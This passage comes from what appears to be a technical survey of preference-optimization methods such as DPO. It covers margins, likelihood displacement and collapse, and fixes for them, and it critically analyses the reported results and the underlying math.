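Sun and colleagues avoid the extra measure by setting margins from the policy's own scores. Their method, γ-PO, recomputes the margins during training. It gives a larger margin to pairs with a large score gap and a smaller one to pairs with a small gap, which they consider more likely to be ambiguous or mislabeled. A penalty keeps the margins from spreading too far apart. Each score below is the average of the two AlpacaEval 2 win rates and the Arena-Hard win rate.

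| Model | DPO | With dynamic margins | SimPO | With dynamic margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 40.7 | 42.0 | 44.1 | 47.1 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 19.9 | 21.0 | 26.9 | 29.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 64.6 | 67.6 | 63.6 | 66.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 39.5 | 45.7 | 40.2 | 46.0 |

Dynamic margins give consistent gains and add less than 1% to training time. It is less clear whether the gains come from resistance to noise. When Sun and colleagues flipped 10% and 20% of the labels for Mistral, dynamic margins improved SimPO by 1.4 and 1.6 points, respectively, compared with 2.1 points with the original labels. If the method worked mainly by discounting bad labels, we would expect it to help more when there are more of them. Using the policy's own scores is also risky, because a correctly labeled pair that the policy ranks wrongly gets a small margin too.

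Rho's method, MADPO, does the opposite. It trains a separate reward model, then strengthens the signal from pairs with a small reward difference and weakens it for pairs with a large one. Rho argues that easy pairs cause overfitting and that close pairs carry the most information. In tests on Reddit summaries with a 7-billion-parameter model, MADPO's net win rate was about 5% higher than its strongest competitor's at ordinary sampling temperatures and 11.3% higher when sampling was very random.

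Both can be right if small differences mean different things in the two datasets. Sun and colleagues built each pair from the best and worst of five answers, so a small gap there may well indicate a mistake. The Reddit pairs are human comparisons of summaries that are often close in quality. To help decide how to treat small gaps, a developer could have two raters label a few hundred of the closest pairs. If the raters agree barely more often than chance, these pairs should get smaller margins. Training again with the margins shuffled among the pairs would also help show whether the gain depends on which pair gets which margin.

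### SLIME's double margin

Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, combine a hinge with a logistic curve. With $\Delta$ for the winner's log-probability minus the loser's, without a reference, the margin part of their loss is

$$\max(0,\; m_h - \Delta)\;\cdot\;\sigma\big(-\kappa(\Delta - m_s)\big)$$

The hard margin $m_h$ is set to 1.5, the soft margin $m_s$ to 1 and the steepness $\kappa$ to 2.5. The magnitude of the loss's gradient with respect to $\Delta$ is then 1.19 at $\Delta = 0$, 0.81 at the soft margin and 0.22 just before the hard margin, where it drops to zero. A plain hinge loss would keep its gradient constant up to the hard margin, and the gradient of a logistic loss would never reach zero.

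The units of the target margin matter more than the shape of the loss. The main formula sums log-probabilities over tokens, but the gradient analysis averages them. For two 200-token answers, a margin of 1.5 nats in the sum is 0.0075 nats per token, which training could reach almost at once. A margin of 1.5 nats in the average is 300 nats in total, which few pairs would ever reach.

SLIME also has a term that raises the winner's probability and another that keeps the loser's tokens from becoming too improbable. Removing one part at a time from a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model shows what each contributes:

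| Version | MT-Bench (1 to 10) | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 6.15 | 13.1% |
| Without the hard margin | 5.90 | 12.4% |
| Without the soft margin | 5.80 | 11.2% |
| Without the loser term | 5.74 | 12.1% |
| Without the winner term | 5.21 | 11.1% |

Each margin seems to help a little, but the Arena-Hard scores have error ranges of about one point either way. The winner term matters most on both tests. Without it, SLIME was hardly better than DPO, which scored 5.15 and 11.8% on the same model.

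### What metric learning adds

In metric learning, contrastive loss and triplet loss differ in where they apply a margin. For two items at distance $d$, contrastive loss adds $d^2$ if they belong to the same class and $\max(0, m - d)^2$ if they don't. The margin $m$ limits only the push between classes, so the pull within a class continues until the items coincide. Triplet loss compares an item's distance to one item from its own class with its distance to one from another class. Both the pull and the push stop once the second distance exceeds the first by the margin.

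As one would expect, *Comparing Contrastive and Triplet Loss* found that contrastive loss shrank the variation within classes earlier and further than triplet loss did. On synthetic data the final variance was 0.031 with contrastive loss and 0.074 with triplet loss, and on handwritten digits it was 0.0030 and 0.0059. Contrastive loss also fell by 90% from its initial value by epoch 27, compared with epoch 43 for triplet loss.

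In the study, 65% of examples were active under contrastive loss and 38% under triplet loss. (The table gives these figures for epoch 100, although the stated training length is 50 epochs.) Half of the pairs sampled for contrastive loss came from the same class, and these are practically always active because the loss pulls them together without a margin. That leaves 15 of the 65 percentage points for the other half, so only about 30% of the pairs that had a margin were still active. The margin therefore switched off examples under both losses. Both losses used a margin of 1, but contrastive loss applies it to a distance and triplet loss to a difference of squared distances, so the two margins aren't equally hard to satisfy.

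In preference training too, a loss term without a margin keeps acting on examples that are already good enough. The logistic loss does this weakly, and SLIME's winner term does it at constant strength. The finding about variation within classes doesn't carry over directly, because the variety of a policy's answers depends on how it spreads probability over all possible answers, not on distances between the recorded ones.

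The share of active examples is also worth tracking in preference training. With a hinge loss, this is the share of pairs below the margin. With the logistic loss, every pair stays active, but a developer can count the pairs whose gradient weight has fallen below 0.05. Without an added margin, these are the pairs with a scaled gap of about 3 or more. If most pairs have passed that point, further training depends on the rest, which may include many of the mislabeled ones.

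## Detecting and preventing collapse

A preference loss can keep falling while the model gets worse. Researchers use "collapse" for several different failures, and each needs its own measurement. In representation collapse, a trained encoder maps different inputs to nearly the same point. When output diversity is lost, the policy produces almost the same output in every sample. In likelihood displacement, the probability of the preferred response falls even though the gap between it and the rejected response grows.

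| Event | What to log | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Representation collapse | Average distance between the features of a few hundred unrelated outputs | The distance shrinks toward zero, or a triplet loss gets stuck at its margin |
| Loss of output diversity | Entropy, and the average distance between 16 outputs sampled for one prompt | Both keep falling after the win rate has stopped rising |
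| Likelihood displacement | Log-probability of the winner and of the loser, each minus the reference policy's | Both fall together |

The first measurement is also a check on the code. If the encoder is meant to be frozen, the average distance between a fixed set of outputs shouldn't change. If it does, the program is training the encoder by mistake.

A fall in diversity is a problem only when it no longer brings better answers. In the dialogue experiment that compared divergences, for example, DPO's answers became less varied while its win rate rose.

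Displacement is easy to miss because many training logs emphasize the gap between the two log-probability ratios and the share of pairs ranked correctly. *C2-DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025) also plots the sum of the ratios, which fell sharply under DPO. The gap and the sum together determine both ratios. If the gap is 30 nats and the sum is 30, the winner has gained 30 nats and the loser is unchanged. If the gap is the same but the sum is −70, the winner has lost 20 nats and the loser has lost 50.

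### Why the winner can lose probability

The DPO loss depends on the policy only through the difference between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, so adding the same number to both leaves the loss unchanged. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this likelihood underdetermination. It allows both probabilities to fall but doesn't force them to. The policy still can't drift freely. When Asadi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with larger values of $\beta$, the model stayed closer to the reference policy.

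The push comes from parameters that both answers share. Write $s_w$ for the gradient of the winner's log-probability, which is the direction in parameter space that raises it fastest, and $s_l$ for the loser's. For one pair, DPO moves the parameters along $s_w - s_l$. A small step of this kind changes the two log-probabilities in proportion to

$$\text{winner: } \lVert s_w \rVert^2 - s_w \cdot s_l, \qquad \text{loser: } s_w \cdot s_l - \lVert s_l \rVert^2$$

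The winner's log-probability falls if $s_w \cdot s_l$ is larger than $\lVert s_w \rVert^2$. Suppose the winner's gradient has length 1, the loser's has length 1.5 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8. The winner's log-probability then changes by $1 - 1.2 = -0.2$ and the loser's by $1.2 - 2.25 = -1.05$. The loss falls because the gap grows by 0.85, even though the winner has become less probable.

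The winner's and loser's gradients, $s_w$ and $s_l$, often point in similar directions. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that $s_w \cdot s_l$ was positive for 71.4% of UltraFeedback test pairs with Llama 3-8B. However similar the gradients are, the winner's probability can fall only if the loser's gradient is longer, which can happen when the loser has more tokens or when its tokens are less probable.

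*Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) shows the winner's log-probability rising slowly at first and then declining, while the loser's falls throughout. The winner's reversal may happen because the gradients of the loser's tokens tend to get larger as training makes those tokens less probable. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its own raw score is one minus its probability, so it grows from 0.1 to 0.9 as the probability drops from 90% to 10%. The same pair can therefore raise the winner's probability early in training and lower it later.

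Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, reproduced the same rise and fall in a small network with four prompts and ten possible responses. Two of the responses never appeared in the training pairs, and late in training they gained the probability that the others lost. The effect was milder when the network already gave both responses in a pair a fairly high probability, as happens when a model writes its own training pairs. However, the network was trained on its pairs for up to 2,000 epochs, whereas DPO usually runs for only one or a few.

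Yan and colleagues explain this by noting that as the loser's probability approaches zero, the derivative of the loss with respect to it grows without limit, while the winner's derivative vanishes. This is true of derivatives with respect to probabilities, but the training gradient uses derivatives with respect to log-probabilities, which are always equal in size for the winner and the loser and shrink together. The imbalance therefore can't explain displacement by itself. Yan and colleagues also point to the tokens and patterns that the two answers share, and this part of their explanation fits the gradient formula.

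### Where the probability goes

Probabilities sum to 1, so any probability the winner and loser lose must go to other outputs. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Unintentional Unalignment*, using prompts that asked a model whether it agreed with a statement and one-word answers. They first trained each model to give the preferred word, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the largest drop in the winner's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

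| Model | Preference | Winner's probability | Words that gained most |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Other spellings of Yes |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes, and other spellings of No |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Yes, Yeah, and other spellings of No |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never, and other spellings of Sure |

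Training a model to prefer "Yes" to "No" can look alarming in the log but does little harm, because probability moves from "Yes" to the same word with a leading space or a lowercase first letter. Training it to prefer "No" to "Never" can make it agree with statements it was supposed to reject. Razin and colleagues found similar results without the initial supervised fine-tuning and with IPO in place of DPO.

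A language model scores each next word by taking the dot product of the word's vector and a hidden vector that summarizes the text so far. Suppose one hidden number, $h$, measures denial, and the words' weights on it are 2 for Never, 1 for No and −1 for Yes. Other features set the starting probabilities at 5% for Never, 85% for No and 10% for Yes. To favor No over Never, training can lower $h$. If $h$ falls by 1, the score falls by 2 for Never and by 1 for No, but rises by 1 for Yes. The new probabilities are 1% for Never, 53% for No and 46% for Yes. The log-probability gap between No and Never has grown by 1 nat, as the loss requires, but the probability of Yes has more than quadrupled.

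Training also changes the words' vectors, which raises the probability of "No" again, so the actual outcome depends on both effects. Razin and colleagues prove that the words that gain the most probability are those whose vectors point most closely in the direction of the winner's vector minus the loser's. When the winner and loser mean nearly the same thing, the subtraction removes much of what they share, and the remaining direction can have little to do with the winner's meaning.

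Shared features can also help. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), one training step on a single pair raised the probability of the preferred answer and its paraphrases, while barely changing the probability of unrelated answers. The paper calls this semantic spillover.

Guo and colleagues list another proposed cause, the squeezing effect, which Ren and Sutherland described in 2025. A model turns scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentiated scores. Lowering one output's log-probability by gradient descent reduces that output's score and raises each of the other outputs' scores in proportion to its own current probability, so the most likely output gains the most. The table shows one such step, of size 1 on the scores, that pushes down an already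 rare output.

| Output | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 70% | 80% |
| Second | 20% | 14% |
| Third | 9% | 6% |
| The one pushed down | 1% | 0.2% |

If the second output were the winner, suppressing a loser that the model almost never produces would have cut the winner's probability by nearly a third.

DPO pushes the winner up while pushing the loser down. If both answers are single words after the same prompt, the two side effects on the other scores cancel exactly, and only the winner's and loser's scores change. Squeezing then has no effect, and displacement must come from shared features, as in the No and Never example. Longer answers diverge after a few tokens, and from that point the loser's tokens follow text that the winner doesn't contain. DPO only pushes down there, so the probability moves to the most likely continuation. Shared features can spread this change to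 other texts. Repeated squeezing also reduces diversity, since one output gains probability and all the others lose it.

### Finding the pairs that cause harm

To predict which pairs cause displacement, Razin and colleagues use the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the model's hidden vectors over the winner's tokens, and $H_l$ the same sum for the loser. The score is

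$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

This is the gradient condition for the preferred response's likelihood to fall, with hidden vectors in place of gradients. Computing it takes only one pass over the dataset and no training.

Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by this score, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, and trained a model on each group. The preferred answers' log-probabilities rose in the lowest-scoring group and fell further in groups with higher scores. Two simpler measures, the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other and the similarity of their final hidden vectors, didn't predict displacement.

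The score favors pairs with long winners. In Llama-3-8B, more than 99% of the inner products between hidden vectors were positive, so a longer loser adds more to the first term and a longer winner adds more to the second. Razin and colleagues therefore use a length-corrected version for filtering.

They tested the filter on a task where displacement can do damage, training models to refuse unsafe prompts. Each model wrote two answers per prompt, and a judge model marked which were refusals. The starting models were already fairly safe, so in more than 70% of pairs both answers were refusals. On those pairs, DPO trained the model to prefer one refusal to another, much like No over Never. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The drops on held-out prompts were similar.

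Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but refusal rates fell again beyond that. Adding a term that rewards the likelihood of the preferred response also prevented the drop, though it raised refusal rates less than filtering did.

Discarding 95% of the data wastes a lot of it and also means less training, so anyone who tries the filter should compare it with training on a random 5% of the pairs. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that very similar pairs may still contain useful local information, even if a loss based on the gap can't use it safely. For safety training, a simple way to get more distinct pairs is to pair a refusal with an answer that complies. Such pairs tended to have low CHES scores.

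### When displacement is harmless

Razin and colleagues point out that DPO often improves general instruction following, which suggests that displacement is usually benign there. A prompt such as "Explain how tides work" has many good answers, so users won't notice if the preferred answer in the training data becomes less probable and equally good ones replace it.

The DPO-Shift experiments support this. Yang and colleagues measured perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, on the preferred answers. It was 19.0 for DPO and 4.5 for their method at its 0.95 setting, so each token was on average about a quarter as probable under DPO as under their method. Yet at the same setting, their method scored no better than DPO on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation that a judge model scores from 1 to 10. Llama 3-8B scored 6.44 with their method and 6.51 with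 DPO, and Qwen 2-7B scored 6.88 with both.

A drop in the preferred response's likelihood is therefore a reason to read samples from the model before deciding whether to stop training. The drop deserves the most attention when only a few kinds of answer are acceptable, as with refusals, arithmetic and code.

### Collapse in metric learning

In metric learning, collapse can be the easiest way for a network to reduce its loss. If a network trained with triplet loss maps every photograph to the same point, the anchor's distances to the positive and the negative are both zero, so the loss equals the margin, which is 0.2 in FaceNet. When the positive is at a squared distance of 0.5 from the anchor and a hard negative is closer, at 0.4, the loss is 0.3, so collapse would reduce it. If the negative is at 0.6 instead, the loss is 0.1, and collapse would raise it. Schroff and colleagues saw collapse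 when they used the hardest negatives, and avoided it by choosing "semi-hard" ones, which are farther from the anchor than the positive but still within the margin.

Squared distance makes collapse harder to escape because its slope is twice the distance. For two points 0.01 apart, the slope is only 0.02, whereas the slope of plain distance is always 1. Hermans and colleagues noticed in early experiments that training with squared distance collapsed more easily, though they didn't run a side-by-side comparison.

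Sometimes only the items within each class merge, while the classes stay apart, as contrastive loss encourages. The margin in triplet loss should prevent this, but only for triplets that satisfy it, and mislabeled items may never satisfy it. The loss can be very low even when the representation no longer distinguishes, for example, two breeds in a class called "dog".

Oursland (2025), in *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models*, traces collapse to a missing term. A Gaussian log-likelihood contains a negative squared distance and also a volume term, which penalizes spreading the probability over a larger region. Many neural losses keep the distance and drop the volume. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by $w > 0$ and the inputs have mean 0 and variance 1. The average of half the squared distance from zero is then $w^2/2$, which is smallest when $w$ shrinks to zero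 and all inputs land on the same point. With the volume term, the quantity to minimize is

$$\frac{w^2}{2} - \log w$$

which is smallest at $w = 1$. For a layer with several outputs, $\log w$ becomes the log-determinant of its weight matrix, which is cheap to compute if the matrix is diagonal or triangular. Oursland notes that networks usually avoid collapse by other means, such as weight decay and normalization layers. The analysis is mathematical and doesn't test how often adding the term would help.

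In preference training, recorded winners and losers can't collapse onto one point while the feature extractor is frozen, but they can if developers train the extractor together with the policy. Even with frozen features, a generator can lose diversity because nothing stops its own outputs from gathering around one point.

Preference training can also lose the volume term. The likelihood of a robot policy that predicts its own variance includes this term, but it cancels from the preference gap when both actions are for the same state. The loss therefore doesn't penalize widening the gap by shrinking the variance, and the policy's actions can become nearly identical.

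The strongest parallel between DPO and triplet loss is that neither fixes absolute values. Adding the same constant to the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses leaves the DPO loss unchanged, just as moving every point by the same amount leaves a triplet loss unchanged. This is harmless in face recognition, which uses only the distances between photographs. But a policy generates text from its absolute probabilities, so the shift changes what users see.

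### How the remedies push on each answer

Filtering does not change the DPO loss. Most other remedies change how hard training pushes the winner up and the loser down, so we can compare them by calculating those pushes. The table shows the pushes, divided by $\beta$, at the start of training and after both answers have become less likely, with implicit rewards of −3 and −6.

| Loss | Start: winner up | Start: loser down | Later: winner up | Later: loser down |
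|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| DPO plus a likelihood term | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Mutual-information loss | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.001 |
| DPO-Shift, factor 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| DPO with its regularizer restored | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.45 |
| DPO with reward calibration | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

(The likelihood term has a weight of half of $\beta$, the restored regularizer has the same weight as the DPO loss, and the calibration row assumes that the loser's gradient is 1.5 times as long as the winner's.)

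DPO's gradient is small in the later state because the gap is already 3. The likelihood term, the mutual-information loss and the restored regularizer all raise the preferred response's probability again. DPO-Shift and reward calibration do little to recover probability that has already been lost, so they have to prevent the drop.

Other methods also address this problem. DPPO puts a smaller weight on the loser's distance, an approach similar to DPO-Shift's, and Pipano and colleagues use nonconvex divergences.

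### Adding a likelihood term

The simplest remedy adds $-\lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ to the loss, which is ordinary supervised training on the winner. The gradient of this term isn't scaled down as the gap between the winner and loser grows. In the SLIME experiments, the term that raises the winner's probability mattered more than either margin.

The constant push can also be too strong. In the table, the push on the winner starts at twice the push on the loser, but the ratio later exceeds ten because DPO's part fades. If the winner and loser are similar, both may then gain probability. In *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) saw this with contrastive preference optimization, an older method that combines a loss on the gap with a likelihood term. Training on the winner also teaches the model to copy its flaws.

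### Noise-contrastive and mutual-information losses

Another approach gives each answer its own term. Lv, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning*, derive such a loss by replacing one estimate of mutual information, a measure of how strongly two variables depend on each other, with a more stable one. With $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ for the implicit rewards, their method, MIO, uses

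$$-\log \sigma(\hat r_w) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma(-\hat r_w) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma(-\hat r_l)$$

The push on the winner is $1 - \tfrac{3}{2}\sigma(\hat r_w)$, which doesn't depend on the loser. It reaches zero when $\sigma(\hat r_w) = 2/3$, at an implicit reward of 0.69, and turns negative above that, so the loss drives the winner's implicit reward toward 0.69 instead of always raising it. Lv and colleagues also argue that MIO keeps suppressing the loser strongly, but their argument again uses derivatives with respect to probabilities. The push on the loser's log-probability is $\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma(\hat r_l)$, which shrinks as the loser becomes less likely.

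During MIO training of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the winners' implicit rewards rose while the losers' fell slightly. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, MIO scored 40.2%, compared with 36.5% for DPO and 37.7% for noise-contrastive alignment (NCA), which Chen, He and colleagues proposed in 2024.

But the pairwise version of NCA has the same formula as MIO. If both runs used that version, the 2.5-point difference between them must come from settings such as $\beta$ or from chance. That makes MIO's 3.7-point lead over DPO less convincing too. On MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, DPO scored slightly higher than MIO (43.7% against 43.4%).

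### DPO-Shift and its trade-off

DPO-Shift multiplies the loser's implicit reward by a factor $f$ slightly below 1:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r_w - f\, \hat r_l\big)$$

If both implicit rewards fall by 10, DPO's loss stays the same, but with $f = 0.95$ the number inside $\sigma$ falls by 0.5, so the loss weakly penalizes making both answers less probable. In the gradient example, the winner's change becomes $1 - 1.2f$, so $f$ must be below 0.83 to stop the fall for that pair.

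Pushing down less on the losing response slows the fall in its likelihood, but Yang and colleagues find that it also slows the growth of the gap between the winning and losing responses for most pairs. With a small $f$, the model mainly imitates the winning responses. At $f = 0.5$, MT-Bench scores fell from DPO's 6.51 to 6.12 for Llama 3-8B and from 6.88 to 6.15 for Qwen 2-7B.

Values of $f$ near 1 did better, but not reliably. Of 16 settings, including some that changed $f$ during training, 7 beat DPO for Llama and 3 for Qwen. With that many settings, some would probably beat DPO by luck. A factor above 1 is dangerous because the loss then rewards lowering the likelihood of both answers together. At $f = 1.05$, Llama soon produced unreadable text.

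### Restoring the dropped regularizer

Guo and colleagues trace underdetermination to something that DPO leaves out when it moves from all possible answers to a finite dataset. Write $u$ for the difference in implicit rewards. The loss for one pair splits into two parts:

$$-\log \sigma(u) = -\frac{u}{2} + \log\big(e^{u/2} + e^{-u/2}\big)$$

The first part raises the winner and lowers the loser, so it needs the rater's label. Swapping the two answers doesn't change the second part, which is smallest when $u = 0$ and so acts as a regularizer that keeps implicit rewards close together. We can apply it to any two answers, labeled or not. Ordinary DPO applies it only within recorded pairs, so nothing ties those answers to the rest of the distribution.

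Applying DPO's regularizer to all possible answers would determine their absolute probabilities, but it would take far too long. Guo and colleagues' method, PRO, needs no extra sampling and treats all answers outside the dataset as one "hyper response", whose probability is 1 minus the total for the answers in the dataset.

For long texts, the recorded answers have a tiny total probability under both models, so the hyper response has a probability of almost 1 under both and an implicit reward of almost zero. The regularizer then pulls each recorded answer's implicit reward toward zero. With the equal weights in the table, the loss is lowest when the winner's reward is about 0.76 and the loser's is about −0.76. At that minimum, the winner is more probable than it was at the start, and the loser's probability has dropped by only a limited amount.

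Guo and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback and reported each method's best results across five values of $\beta$. IFEval measures whether answers follow explicit formatting instructions.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | MT-Bench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.4% | 5.52 | 19.2% |
| NCA | 17.2% | 6.03 | 26.4% |
| PRO, pairwise version | 20.2% | 6.06 | 29.0% |

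PRO was also steadier during training. On dialogue data with $\beta = 0.1$, the length and win rate of its answers hardly changed, while DPO's answers grew much longer and their win rate fell.

The strength of the regularizer can determine whether training works. In one test, Guo and colleagues labeled individual answers as good or bad, then discarded 99% of the good ones. With a weak regularizer, the model produced repeated and meaningless tokens and won only 5.6% of comparisons. Making the regularizer seven times as strong raised the win rate to 57.2%.

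### The disentanglement band

Chen and colleagues keep the loss and rebalance its gradient. Let $k$ be the push on the winner divided by the push on the loser, and let $\rho$ be the cosine between their gradients. If $\rho$ is positive, the winner holds steady or rises and the loser holds steady or falls when

$$\rho\, \frac{\lVert s_l \rVert}{\lVert s_w \rVert} \;\le\; k \;\le\; \frac{1}{\rho}\, \frac{\lVert s_l \rVert}{\lVert s_w \rVert}$$

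They call this range the disentanglement band. Both answers become less likely when $k$ is below the band and more likely when it is above. In the earlier example, with $\rho = 0.8$ and a loser's gradient 1.5 times as long as the winner's, the band runs from 1.2 to about 1.9. DPO always has $k = 1$, so both fall. The likelihood term in the table starts at $k = 2$, so both rise. The band narrows as the two gradients become more alike, and at $\rho = 1$ its width is zero.

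The proposed remedy, reward calibration, strengthens one push and weakens the other so that $k$ equals the ratio of the gradient lengths. In the example, this ratio is 1.5, the middle of the band on a logarithmic scale. The program estimates the lengths from the output layer and smooths them over recent steps, which raised training time for a Mistral model from about 11 hours to 11.4 hours. The guarantee covers only a small step on a single pair, so updates from other pairs can still lower a winner's probability.

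For Mistral-7B, calibration raised DPO's average over six benchmarks from 24.3% to 36.4%, but a failed run or a fault in the evaluation could account for most of the gain. On three of the six benchmarks, uncalibrated DPO had exactly the same scores as a broken run of another method. That run scored 0% on GSM8K, while DPO scored a normal 37.6%. SimPO, which scored 36.4% before calibration, gained only 0.01 points from it.

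The results for Qwen2.5-7B, where calibration raised DPO's average from 44.8% to 45.3%, are probably more typical. Calibration kept the likelihood of preferred responses from falling more reliably than it improved benchmark scores, as we would expect if much of the displacement was harmless.

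## Testing whether the policy can express the raters' preferences

DPO can train without any sign of collapse and still converge to the wrong policy. The derivation assumes that the model can express a policy whose implicit rewards equal the raters' rewards, apart from a constant for each prompt. If it can't, the model is misspecified, and more of the same data doesn't help.

A policy can fail to express the raters' preferences in two ways. The raters may follow the Bradley-Terry model but have rewards that a restricted policy can't express. Or their choices may not fit any rewards, in which case a larger model can't express them either.

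### The nearest rewards the policy can express

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work out where DPO ends up when the policy is too restricted. For two answers $a$ and $b$ to a prompt, let $n_{ab}$ be the number of comparisons between them, $p^*_{ab}$ the share of raters who choose $a$, and $p^\theta_{ab}$ the share that the policy's implicit rewards predict. With many raters, DPO minimizes

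$$\sum_{a,b} n_{ab}\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p^*_{ab} \,\|\, p^\theta_{ab}\big)$$

If some policy makes every term zero, it minimizes the loss whatever the counts are. Otherwise DPO finds the policy that comes closest to the raters' preferences, weighting each pair by its number of comparisons. A pair with 1,000 comparisons has a hundred times the weight of a pair with 10, and a pair that nobody compared has none.

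### Three answers and one parameter

Gopalan and colleagues give an example with one prompt and three answers, whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. (The paper first gives them as 2, 3 and 1, but subtracting 1 from each leaves every comparison unchanged.) The second answer is the best. The policy has a single trainable parameter $\theta$:

$$\pi_\theta = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\theta} + e^{-\theta}}\,\big(e^{\theta},\; e^{-\theta},\; 1\big)$$

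The reference policy has $\theta = 0$ and gives each answer a probability of one third. Up to a shared constant, the implicit rewards are $\beta\theta$, $-\beta\theta$ and 0. Matching the raters on the first and third answers takes $\beta\theta = 1$. Matching them on the second and third takes $\beta\theta = -2$, and on the first and second $\beta\theta = -0.5$. No value of $\theta$ does all three, so the result depends on which pairs the raters compared. With $\beta = 1$:

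| Comparisons in the data | $\theta$ | First answer | Second (best) | Third | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| Nearly all first against third | 1 | 67% | 9% | 24% | 0.85 |
| Nearly all first against second | −0.5 | 19% | 51% | 31% | 1.20 |
| Nearly all second against third | −2 | 2% | 87% | 12% | 1.75 |
| Equal numbers of each | −0.43 | 21% | 48% | 31% | 1.17 |

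In the second row, the raters prefer the first answer to the third, and training correctly raises the first relative to the third. But this policy can raise the first answer only by lowering the second, which is the best. The second answer drops from 33% to 9%, and the mean reward falls from 1 to 0.85, although every label is right and the raters follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. If the other two pairs are equally common, training goes in the wrong direction once comparisons of the first and third answers exceed about 65% of the total.

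A larger $\beta$ reduces the damage but doesn't eliminate it. With $\beta = 10$, $\theta$ rises only to 0.1 and the mean reward falls to 0.97. RLHF with accurate rewards doesn't have this problem, since it can always stay at the reference policy. For $\beta = 1$, the best $\theta$ for RLHF is about −1, which gives a mean reward of 1.42.

It is less clear how much of this applies to language models. Gopalan and colleagues argue that misspecification is typical because possible prompts and answers far outnumber a model's parameters. But the sum above includes only pairs that raters compared, and a model with billions of parameters can probably fit most datasets of 60,000 pairs. Misspecification is a greater risk when training changes only a small part of the model, such as a low-rank adapter.

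### AuxDPO

The fix that Gopalan and colleagues propose, AuxDPO, adds a trainable offset $\delta$ to each recorded answer's implicit reward. Free offsets could explain all the labels and leave the policy nothing to learn, so AuxDPO restricts them to changes in reward that wouldn't move the RLHF solution. For one prompt, the condition is

$$\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,\delta(a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a) = 0$$

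In the example, the first two answers must therefore have the same offset. Offsets of 1.5, 1.5 and 0 with $\beta\theta = -0.5$ then reproduce the true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The solution is the same for any mix of comparisons that includes at least two of the three pairs. With $\beta = 1$, $\theta$ moves in the right direction but only about half as far as under RLHF, because the condition is accurate only when $\beta$ is large.

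The table shows Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, after training on general preference data (UltraFeedback) or on pairs made from MMLU-Pro. DPOP is a variant of DPO that penalizes a fall in the winner's probability.

| Method | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on MMLU-Pro pairs |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
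| IPO | 31.7% | 47.2% |
| DPOP | 32.6% | 48.3% |
| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

AuxDPO also did significantly better than DPO when only the last layer or a small adapter was trainable, as we would expect if misspecification were the cause. But the results above come from training the whole model, where the theory gives less reason to expect a gain. If there are more parameters than recorded answers and the answers' gradients are linearly independent, only zero offsets satisfy the condition exactly, and AuxDPO becomes ordinary DPO. The program enforces the condition with a penalty, so the offsets can still differ from zero, and they act as a target margin for each pair in the loss. A comparison with learned margins that ignore the condition would help show whether the gains come from the condition or from the extra flexibility.

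### What a preference label means

Even a policy that can express anything needs labels that point to the right target. Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, ask when DPO's log-ratio is the right score for learning a target policy $\pi^*$. Suppose each winner comes from the reference policy and each loser from a weaker policy $\pi_l$. Given two texts $a$ and $b$, the chance that $a$ is the winner is then

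$$\sigma\left(\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_l(a)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}{\pi_l(b)}\right)$$

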